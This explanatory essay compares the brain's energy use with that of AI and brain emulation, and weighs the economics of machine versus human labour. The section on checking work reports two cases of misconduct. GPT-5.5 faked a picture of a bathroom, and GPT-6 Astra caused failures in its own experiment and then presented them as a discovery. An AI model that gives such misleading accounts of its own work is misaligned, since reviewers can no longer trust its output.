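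| Power to outdo one person threefold | Watts | Share of US generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.7 × 10^14 | 81,000% |
| With the division corrected | 2.4 × 10^14 | 20,000% |
| Also with the thousandfold saving | 2.4 × 10^11 | 20% |
| Also on H100 chips | 1.4 × 10^10 | 1% |

Fourteen gigawatts is a huge amount of power for one mind, but a large country could supply it. Eight billion also seems the wrong multiplier, because much of humanity's thinking consists of people separately deciding what to cook or how to get to work. A machine could skip those decisions and still solve problems that no human team can.

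### Whether equal intelligence needs equal complexity

The argument depends most on its first premise, since a machine that doesn't have to match the brain's computation doesn't need the energy to do so. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, had already rejected a similar premise in a reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had written that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that closing the gap with a 10-watt brain would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years. Sandberg pointed out that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, not every three, which would shorten the time to 63 years. Krauss's power figure also implied that a graphics chip was equivalent to about a hundred-billionth of a brain, which seemed far too low because such chips could already transcribe speech fairly well.

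Sandberg's main objection was that a task's energy use depends on the level at which a system carries it out. Adding up a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, because the person does it in a roundabout way while the computer does it directly. Neurons could probably do the sum quickly if wired together for it, but human thought takes place at a higher and more general level. Similarly, a designed AI might spend energy only on the higher-level steps of reasoning, without the billions of neural firings that produce them in a person.

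Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this reply. They hold that success at a limited task such as writing text doesn't count, and that clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable enough to be truly intelligent. This was easier to defend in 2023. The ARC-AGI-3 games test adaptation to an unfamiliar environment, and Astra learned most of them in fewer moves than the human baseline. It used perhaps 200 kilowatt-hours a game, less than a millionth of the energy that the Erasi equation, as published, requires to outdo one person for one second. Stiefel and Coggan's example of a demanding task, building a footpath with several tools and materials, is a harder test, and success at a game on a small grid is little evidence that a machine could do it. But the premise is about intelligence in general, and it has already failed for much of what people use their intelligence to do.

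Sandberg looked for the minimum power physically needed to copy the brain's dynamics. In one simple model of a spiking network, small differences in the starting state grow so quickly that the network loses about one bit of information with each spike. At 10^11 spikes a second, the Landauer limit implies a minimum of roughly 10^-10 watts. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound. He doesn't claim to know how little energy intelligence can use, and says that nobody can know until they understand how it works.

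Coggan returned to the subject in 2026 with Chiel and colleagues. They repeat the Erasi result unchanged, but describe it as the energy needed to mimic the human brain, given what is known about its computations. This claim is easier to defend than one about every possible superintelligence. They use the result to argue for research into how nervous systems save energy, and suggest that the brain's basic unit of computation may be smaller than the neuron, such as a dendrite, a synapse or an ion channel.

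### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has emulated even a small brain completely. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the closest attempt at a human-scale model, which researchers at Fudan University ran in 2024. It simulated about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons, using 14,000 GPUs and running at 1/120 of natural speed. The GPUs spent much of the run waiting for messages from one another. The team also had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

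The same year, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a fruit fly model based on better data, the complete wiring diagram of the fly's 140,000 neurons. When they fed sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a real fly and set off feeding. But the model can't fly, learn or court a mate, and the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere.

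According to MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media* page for the 2025 review, the main obstacle is a shortage of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. To set a model's parameters, researchers need to know how neurons connect and how they behave. The best optical recordings follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17 trillion readings a second. Even in the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover only about half the neurons when the worm is immobilised and less than a third when it can move.

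Brain wiring diagrams are quickly getting cheaper. The first one, for a worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, and recent ones for flies cost about $100 per neuron. For a human diagram to cost less than a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron. Much of the expense is human proofreading, which a Google tool called PATHFINDER has reduced about 80-fold.

Schons expects a convincing fly-sized emulation in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could easily come 20 to 50 years later. He expects AI to speed up only some of the steps, because software can't eliminate the time needed to prepare and image tissue. The first human emulation would combine data from many people, so it would not have any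 particular person's memories.

### The cost of an hour of emulated thought

Schons estimates that, if the data existed, a human brain emulation built from the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, mainly for their memory. A more realistic version, which divides each neuron into five sections and lets synapses change with use, would need a similar number, but only under some favourable assumptions.

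The brain has about 1.7 × 10^14 synapses. Updating each one 10,000 times a second takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives needs about 100 FLOPs per update, or 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s if each synapse receives one spike a second. Updating the neurons takes another 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Updating them only when a spike arrives wouldn't save much because, as the 2008 roadmap points out, a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives a spike every tenth of a millisecond, which is the length of the program's time step.

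That leaves memory as the constraint. At about 20 bytes per synapse, the emulation has to store 3.5 × 10^15 bytes, which fills the memory of 44,000 H100s. If the program can discard the weakest half of the synapses, about 20,000 are enough. Those GPUs would draw 14 megawatts, so an hour of thought at human speed would use 14 megawatt-hours. GLM 5.2 used 73 watt-hours for each hour of expert work it saved, about 190,000 times less.

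At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, 200 times the fee of an expert who charges $200. Running the emulation at five times human speed would cut the cost of an hour's expert work to $8,000, or 40 times the fee. The speed is limited because all the chips have to finish each step before any can start the next. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds per step, but at ten times they would have only 10, and the neurons' arithmetic takes about 11.

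The gap with AI is even wider. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, using 8 to 16 chips per copy, and each copy can serve many people at once.

These ratios could be far too high. Developers might train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, as they already train small language models to imitate larger ones. If it needed only the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks, one H100 could do the arithmetic for $2 an hour. But storing what the synapses hold, which Olin-Ammentorp puts at 59 trillion bytes in the lowest estimate, would fill the memory of about 740 H100s, at $1,480 an hour. The smaller network might need less memory, but nobody knows whether it would keep matching a person's memories and opinions over months, which looks much harder than copying their next few seconds of behaviour.

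The ratios could also be too low, because the estimate leaves out most of the chemistry by which sleep, hormones and drugs affect learning. An emulation without that chemistry might think normally for a minute but then fail to form memories the way a person does.

A wage is also the wrong comparison for uses of an emulation that no person could be hired for, such as testing a thousand changes to the same brain or spending time with a dead relative. An emulation may be worth a great deal to people who want these things, even if it is an inefficient office worker.

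### Chips that borrow from the brain

Neuromorphic hardware copies selected features of nervous tissue without copying any particular brain. An ordinary chip fetches numbers from separate memory and multiplies them whether or not the result matters. Many neuromorphic chips store each artificial synapse beside the circuit that uses it and compute only when a spike arrives, so parts of the network with few spikes use little energy. Intel's Loihi 2 sends spikes between artificial neurons in this way. Chiel and colleagues also mention the company SpiNNcloud's multi-core machines, which connect nearby neurons densely and distant ones sparsely.

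The measured savings depend heavily on the task. In *Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), Peter Blouw and colleagues tested the first Loihi chip on recognising a spoken keyword. Loihi used 0.27 millijoules per decision above its idle power, compared with 30 for a graphics card and 1.5 for a low-power chip made for small devices. The saving over the graphics card was hundredfold partly because the card was a large, old chip doing a tiny job, one input at a time, so the roughly fivefold saving over the low-power chip is the fairer comparison.

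Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed several years of such experiments in *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing with Loihi* (2021). Standard image-recognition networks gained little or nothing from the Loihi chip. The energy savings of a hundredfold or more came from networks with sparse activity, feedback and precisely timed spikes, on problems such as finding a good solution under many constraints. So the hardware saves energy mainly when the program also works somewhat like a nervous system, which excludes most commercial AI.

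IBM's NorthPole chip copies only the brain's placement of memory close to computation, and doesn't use spikes. On a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a similar manufacturing process. But it holds only 224 million bytes, so storing Kimi K2's trillion parameters at 4 bits each would take more than 2,200 of these chips.

Emulating a human brain on neuromorphic hardware would still take far more power than the brain uses. Intel's Hala Point, a cabinet of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Matching the number of synapses in a human brain would take about 1,330 of these cabinets, which would draw up to 3.5 megawatts. That is a quarter of the power of 20,000 H100s, but 170,000 times what the brain uses.

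### Memory and learning over multiplication

Olin-Ammentorp argues that neuromorphic engineers should stop concentrating on reducing the energy used by arithmetic. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in a survey he uses performed fewer than 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, his lowest estimate for the brain's synapses. But some chips that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers already match or exceed that estimate, and he expects an ordinary digital multiplication to use no more energy than a synaptic event within about a decade. The industry is making this progress without copying the brain any more closely.

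Memory has improved much less. The fastest kind needs six transistors per bit and has almost stopped shrinking. The largest system in the survey holds 288 billion bytes, and he estimates that the brain's synapses hold 200 to 2,000 times as much. Data centres use batching to spread the energy of reading memory over many requests, but a household robot has only one user. In the earlier batching example, a single request used 21 joules per token, 20 of them for reading the parameters. Eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save at most 1 joule, while halving the energy used for reading would save 10.

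One remedy is to do the arithmetic inside the memory. Some designs multiply by passing a current through a component whose resistance represents a parameter. However, the circuits that convert the result back into digital numbers can cancel much of the efficiency gain, and digital arithmetic keeps getting more efficient as it uses shorter numbers. Olin-Ammentorp also suggests storing parameters in flash memory, the kind used in phones, which manufacturers can still make denser by stacking layers. Flash wears out after a limited number of changes, but this hardly matters for parameters that seldom change.

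Parameters that seldom change are a weakness, though, if a machine has to learn while in use. Standard training adjusts every parameter, and new training can erase what a model learned earlier unless the developer mixes in old data. The brain changes mainly the synapses involved in an experience, using nearby signals, and replays recent events during sleep so that they don't overwrite older memories. No method yet does the same for large language models efficiently and well. Copying how the brain learns would therefore be more valuable than copying its memory design, but it is more speculative, because chips with such memory already work.

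### Whether the material matters

Some philosophers doubt that any chip can copy the brain efficiently. They start from medium independence, the idea that a process is the same whatever carries it out. Morse code works equally well with flashes of light, sounds or marks on paper, because only the difference between short and long matters. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that the brain's computations are medium-independent, and cites artificial networks that resemble the visual system as evidence.

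Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), asks instead whether anyone could feasibly build the same system from a different material. For the brain, this would require a description that accounts for all its known cognitive abilities and that engineers could implement, with available resources, in something other than living cells. Chirimuuta argues that no such description exists because the brain has to use its material efficiently. A person who signals by holding one arm either up or down conveys one bit. Holding the arm at one of 16 distinguishable angles conveys four bits, but this code depends on how arms move and would be hard to transfer to a light switch. In general, a system gets the most from its material by using as many of the material's physical properties as possible. A digital computer uses very few of them and consumes energy,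 on cooling for example, to stop the rest from interfering. Evolution would have selected against such waste, so the brain's thinking probably depends on its chemistry.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that computation means carrying out a formal procedure, and that neurons can carry it out in their own way without the procedure depending on them. Chirimuuta replies that being able in principle to run the procedure on something other than neurons is little use if it takes a data centre the size of Asia.

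Chirimuuta's economic argument is right for coarse signals but not for precise ones. Random noise makes fine differences hard to signal, and by the rule that Cannell used for synapses, going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as many charged particles. The same change raises the energy of a digital multiplication only fourfold, if that energy is proportional to the number of bits erased. Chirimuuta accepts that digital machines use extra energy to be precise, but for exact work they often need less than analog signals would. The brain itself uses all-or-nothing spikes over long distances, which discard most of the detail in a neuron's voltage, so evolution did sometimes sacrifice physical detail for a reliable signal.

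The brain's abilities may not depend on every property that its cells exploit. Drugs that alter brain chemistry change mood, memory and attention, which supports Chirimuuta's view. But a small model by Spieler and colleagues reproduced the spikes of a detailed neuron model with a tiny fraction of the parameters that earlier networks needed. Chirimuuta herself cites a heavily simplified model of the visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

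She notes that nobody has worked out how much energy it would take to simulate the brain's chemical signals as well as its electrical ones. The 2008 roadmap's figure for the metabolome level, 10 to 100 terawatts, is a rough guide. If human thought depends on that much chemistry, copying it digitally is out of reach for now. A spiking network, if that is enough, would need 1 to 10 megawatts, which many data centres already use.

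Chirimuuta's conclusion applies only to machines that reach human-like intelligence, including understanding and consciousness, by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence. A machine with that kind of intelligence can use the strengths of its own material, as the brain uses those of cells, so her argument doesn't imply a minimum amount of energy it would need to draft a contract or prove a theorem.

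## When a less efficient machine can still compete

Running an emulated human brain on today's chips would take about 14 megawatts, 700,000 times what the brain uses. Gaps like this lead some people to conclude that machines with human abilities would be too wasteful to take over much work. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A machine that matches human thought needs many times the brain's energy to do the same work.
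2. Energy is a binding cost, meaning that it decides which way of doing the work is cheaper.
3. Employers choose the cheaper way.
4. So people keep the work.

An emulation would need many times the brain's energy, but a chatbot often uses less energy per word than a person talking. Systems that do whole professional tasks fall in between. In tests by Zeinali and colleagues, GLM 5.2 took an average of 22.7 minutes per task and drew about 316 watts while it worked, about as much as 16 brains. Because it worked faster than an expert, it used 73 watt-hours for each expert hour it saved, less than four brains would use in an hour.

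The claim that energy decides the price is easier to test, because electricity and labour both have known prices.

### What the electricity costs

Suppose a machine needs k times the brain's 20 watts to keep up with a person. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), its electricity costs

0.02 kilowatts × k × $0.10 = $0.002 × k an hour.

That equals the person's pay when k is 500 times the hourly wage. For someone who earns $20 an hour, the break-even point is k = 10,000.

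| Machine | k | Power per worker replaced | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a brain | 1 | 20 W | $0.002 |
| GLM 5.2, per expert hour saved | 3.7 | 73 W | $0.007 |
| A hundred times less efficient than a brain | 100 | 2 kW | $0.20 |
| Ten thousand times less efficient | 10,000 | 200 kW | $20 |
| An emulated brain on H100 chips | 700,000 | 14 MW | $1,400 |

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Cannell's model of wires, wrote that even if a computer needed 10,000 times the brain's power to run a brain-like algorithm, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. That isn't quite right at $0.10 per kWh, because the electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is more than any US state's minimum wage. It would be right at $0.07 per kWh, and most of the work that AI companies hope to automate pays well above the minimum.

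Cannell agrees that energy is a tiny part of what a worker costs, about 0.1% by his estimate, and says that most of the rest pays for intangibles such as knowledge. But he infers that a machine 10,000 times less efficient than a person could not compete. He and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, because the break-even depends on what the worker costs. At $0.10 per kWh, the body's 100 watts cost one cent an hour, so a share of 0.1% implies a worker who costs $10 an hour. The break-even is k = 5,000 for that worker and k = 75,000 for an engineer at $150 an hour.

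People also get their energy from food, which costs more than electricity. Someone who spends $10 a day on food and uses 2.4 kWh of energy pays about $4 per kWh, 40 times the price of electricity. At that price, running a 20-watt brain costs 8 cents an hour, the same as running an 800-watt machine on electricity.

### What the electricity bill leaves out

An employer who uses a machine pays for the chips, the building and the people who keep them running, as well as the electricity. Including Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and other hardware, an H100 chip uses about 1.7 kilowatts, which costs about 17 cents an hour. Renting one costs about $2 an hour from a cheap provider. Zeinali and colleagues used Amazon's July 2026 price of $55.04 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $6.88 per chip. Electricity is therefore only 2.5 to 8.5% of the rental price.

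At those rents, a machine costs $1.17 to $4.04 per kWh it uses, instead of $0.10. To compete with a worker who earns $20 an hour, it can use at most 250 to 850 times the brain's power, instead of 10,000 times. A brain emulation is far above that limit, and GLM 5.2 is well below it.

Renting the hardware to run GLM 5.2 cost $1.92 per task, of which the metered electricity would account for about 1.2 cents. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, took almost the same time and cost $1.98 per task, yet used 68% less energy. An employer who looked only at the bill wouldn't notice the difference in energy use. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that running the model is also a small part of the cost of automating a task with computer vision, even assuming the worker it replaces makes a decision every second.

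### Failed attempts and checking

The largest omitted cost is usually human labour, because somebody has to check the machine's work and redo it when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, calculated this for the 220 professional tasks that Zeinali and colleagues later reused. If an expert lets a model try once, checks the result and does the task personally if the model's version is worse, the expected cost is

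M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of checking its work, w the share of tasks on which graders prefer the model's work to an expert's, and H the cost of having the expert do the task. On average H was $361, for almost seven hours of work. Checking took 109 minutes and cost $86.

| Model | Share of tasks won (w) | Cost of running the model | Cost with checking and redoing | Change from $361 |
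|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | 11% more |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | 5% less |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | 11% less |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | 15% less |

GPT-5 appears 474 times cheaper than the expert if the cost of checking and redoing its work is left out. GPT-4o costs a tenth as much to run as GPT-5, but using it costs more than not using AI. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the general rule that a setup with a lower price per run can raise total spending if it causes more rework.

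By this formula, a model saves money only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H. With these averages, it has to win at least 24% of the time, and nearly all of that threshold comes from the cost of checking. A model that always won would cost $87 per task, about a quarter of the expert's fee. Making GPT-5 free to run would save only 76 cents more. But its running cost could rise 72-fold, to $55, before it stopped saving money.

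These figures come from OpenAI, which developed all four models, but two of the method's assumptions count against them. It assumes that an expert redoes any work graders judged worse than a human expert's, although they most often rated such work from GPT-5 as acceptable but not as good. It also assumes that people don't get quicker at checking with practice. However, the method favors the models by leaving out the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

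*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses the same reasoning to model a whole economy. In its model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing, including retries, and human review together cost no more than the wage. If a person would take an hour at $40 and reviewing the machine's version takes 15 minutes, the firm can spend up to $30 on computing.

### Prices for the same work

In most published comparisons, machines cost much less per attempt than people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people charged an average of $24.79 for a set of office and computing tasks, while AI agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. These prices include failed attempts but not the cost of checking the work.

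The advantage tends to shrink as jobs get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI agents doing software engineering in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He divided a given budget by the number of hours a person would need for the longest task a model could complete half the time on that budget. A human engineer costs about $120 an hour whether the job takes one hour or eight. Agents cost between $0.40 and $40 for an hour of human work at their most economical task length, but much more near the limit of their abilities.

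| Agent | Cheaper tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour, on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, on 90-minute tasks |

Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR had to estimate them. These models are also more than a year old, and newer ones can handle far longer tasks. The prices are less informative than the overall pattern, which is that an agent can cost less than a person for most of the work it can do but more for the hardest part.

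The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR has since turned this pattern into a measure. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 including their pay at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. The models could spend up to $10,000 each and started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers its estimate for people very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

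Freelance work gives a broader test with real prices. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000 in total, an average of about 25 hours and $583 each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in 2026 human judges rated Anthropic's Fable 5 at least as good as the professional on 15.8% of the projects. The best agent had reached 2.5% when the test came out less than a year earlier.

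Each attempt by Fable 5 could cost up to $150. If every attempt had cost that much, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the professional's price. Most attempts probably cost less, since the organisers set the limit so that few would reach it. Fable 5 would break even at an average of $92 per attempt if the projects it succeeded on were of average value and checking were free.

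Checking takes effort, and AI can't yet do it reliably for this kind of work. The organisers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, which the judge could have discovered only by opening the crude 3D model behind it. Zeinali and colleagues also relied on an AI judge, so GLM 5.2's success rates may be too high.

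Even the newest models don't yet replace an employee on many open-ended jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important discovery. A reviewer would have to understand the whole experiment to catch that. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models didn't meet the standard in a later round either.

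The machines failed in all of these cases because their work wasn't good enough, not because of the price of energy. A more efficient chip would have produced the same work.

### Speed, copies and uneven strengths

A bar-tailed godwit can cross the Pacific on its own body fat, while an airliner burns tonnes of fuel over the same distance. People still buy airline tickets because the aircraft carries hundreds of passengers and arrives in half a day. So a machine that uses far more energy can succeed when buyers care about something else. Energy still matters, since fuel is one of an airline's largest costs. The comparison also doesn't show that AI can do what people do, because aircraft succeeded at a job that birds had never done.

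Buyers of AI may care about speed. Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 took 84% less time than experts who used AI on the tasks where it matched or beat them. A company whose website has crashed might pay for ten times the electricity to have it back an hour sooner.

Machines can also work at night. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so a machine in constant use works as many hours as 4.4 employees. The saving depends on having enough work to keep the machine busy. An employer who rents a machine all year but uses it for only 2,000 hours pays 4.4 times as much for each useful hour as one who uses it constantly.

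A less efficient machine can also compete because it can be copied. Thousands of children have entered full-time schools for the board game Go in the hope of becoming champions. Almost all of them fail, and the few who succeed stay at the top for perhaps ten years. A developer has to train a champion Go program only once and can then run it on any number of computers with no loss of skill. But every copy has the same weaknesses, so a mistake that one person might make once can happen in thousands of offices on the same day.

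An average also hides large differences between tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the time a professional needed for a project didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A client who knew in advance which 15.8% of projects Fable 5 could handle would pay at most $150 for work worth about $583, and hire people for the rest. Epoch AI has started to divide its work this way. Its staff now partly automate making basic charts, a task Hong and colleagues dropped from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

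The original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), measures savings on the same principle. For each project, it uses the cheapest method that produces acceptable work. If no AI system produces acceptable work for less than the professional's price, the saving counts as zero, so failures on some projects don't cancel out savings on others.

### When energy does bind

Even when energy is cheap for each machine, the electricity supply can limit how many machines run. A machine that needs 100 times the brain's power draws 2 kilowatts, which costs only 20 cents an hour. A billion of them would draw 2 terawatts, more than half of the world's average electricity use of about 3.5 terawatts. Building that much supply would take many years, however profitable the machines were. At GLM 5.2's 316 watts, a billion machines would draw 0.32 terawatts, or 9% of the world's use.

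A shortage would raise the price of electricity, but the machines' owners would be among the last buyers to cut back. If each machine did work worth $20 an hour and had no other costs, its owner could pay up to $10 per kWh, a hundred times the price assumed here. Few factories or households could pay that much. A shortage would therefore slow the spread of machines and raise everyone else's bills long before it made the machines unprofitable.

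One reader of Cannell's analysis inferred that electricity would limit AI to the equivalent of about a billion people until the world built more power stations. Another replied that the staff of the rocket company SpaceX use no more energy than the same number of schoolchildren, but can launch rockets. A limit on energy limits the number of machines of a given design, but is a much weaker guide to what they could achieve together.

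The comparison also changes if sunlight or land is the scarce resource. Plants store roughly 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, so feeding a 100-watt body takes at least 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels convert about 20% and power lines lose about a tenth of that, so a 2-kilowatt machine needs about 11 kilowatts. A machine that is 100 times less efficient than a brain therefore needs about as much sunlight as a vegetarian, and less than anyone who eats much meat, because animals use up most of the energy in their feed. Whether it is fair to count the inefficiency of plants against the brain is another question about which energy losses to include.

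Energy becomes a constraint much sooner for anything that has to carry its own supply, as Cannell notes about robots. A lithium-ion battery stores about 250 watt-hours per kilogram. For an eight-hour shift, a robot would need 64 kilograms of batteries just to run a 2-kilowatt computer, while a 20-watt brain would need 0.64 kilograms. The electricity would cost only $1.60, so the problem is the weight of the batteries and getting rid of the heat. A robot can avoid carrying the computer by sending its data to a data centre, but then it depends on a good connection and has to wait for each reply. That may be acceptable for planning a route, but not for catching a falling glass. Copying the brain's efficiency would therefore be very valuable in phones, robots and drones.

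### Comparative advantage

Limits on the number of machines also affect whether people keep their work. Economists have long argued that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should specialise where it has a comparative advantage, meaning in the work for which it gives up the least other output. The same reasoning can apply to people and machines.

Suppose a machine can review 20 contracts or conduct 2 interviews in an hour, while a person can review one contract or conduct one interview. The machine is better at both tasks. But in the time it takes to conduct an interview, the machine could review 10 contracts, while the person could review only one. A company has 100 hours of machine time and 100 hours of staff time, and needs 100 interviews.

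| Who conducts the interviews | Interviews | Contracts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, for 50 of their hours | 100 | 1,100 |
| People, for all of their hours | 100 | 2,000 |

The company does better if it employs people for the interviews, although the machines are twice as fast at them.

This depends on the machines being scarce. If the company can rent another machine for $2 an hour, it can buy interviews for $1 each, so it won't pay a person more than $1 an hour to conduct them. If a shortage of chips or electricity pushes the rent up to $40, a person can earn up to $20. Comparative advantage means there is some work people could usefully do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

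The model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* gives the same result. If the price of computing doubles, a task can require only half as much computing before the firm gives it to a person instead. More efficient machines move tasks from people to AI. People's wages would therefore be safer if machines stayed short of energy, even though energy is now a trivial part of each machine's cost.

So far, AI is also creating work for some people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study published in November 2026 with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This is consistent with AI making some human skills more valuable. The study doesn't show whether freelancers as a whole earn more, because clients who now give a job to a machine may never advertise it.
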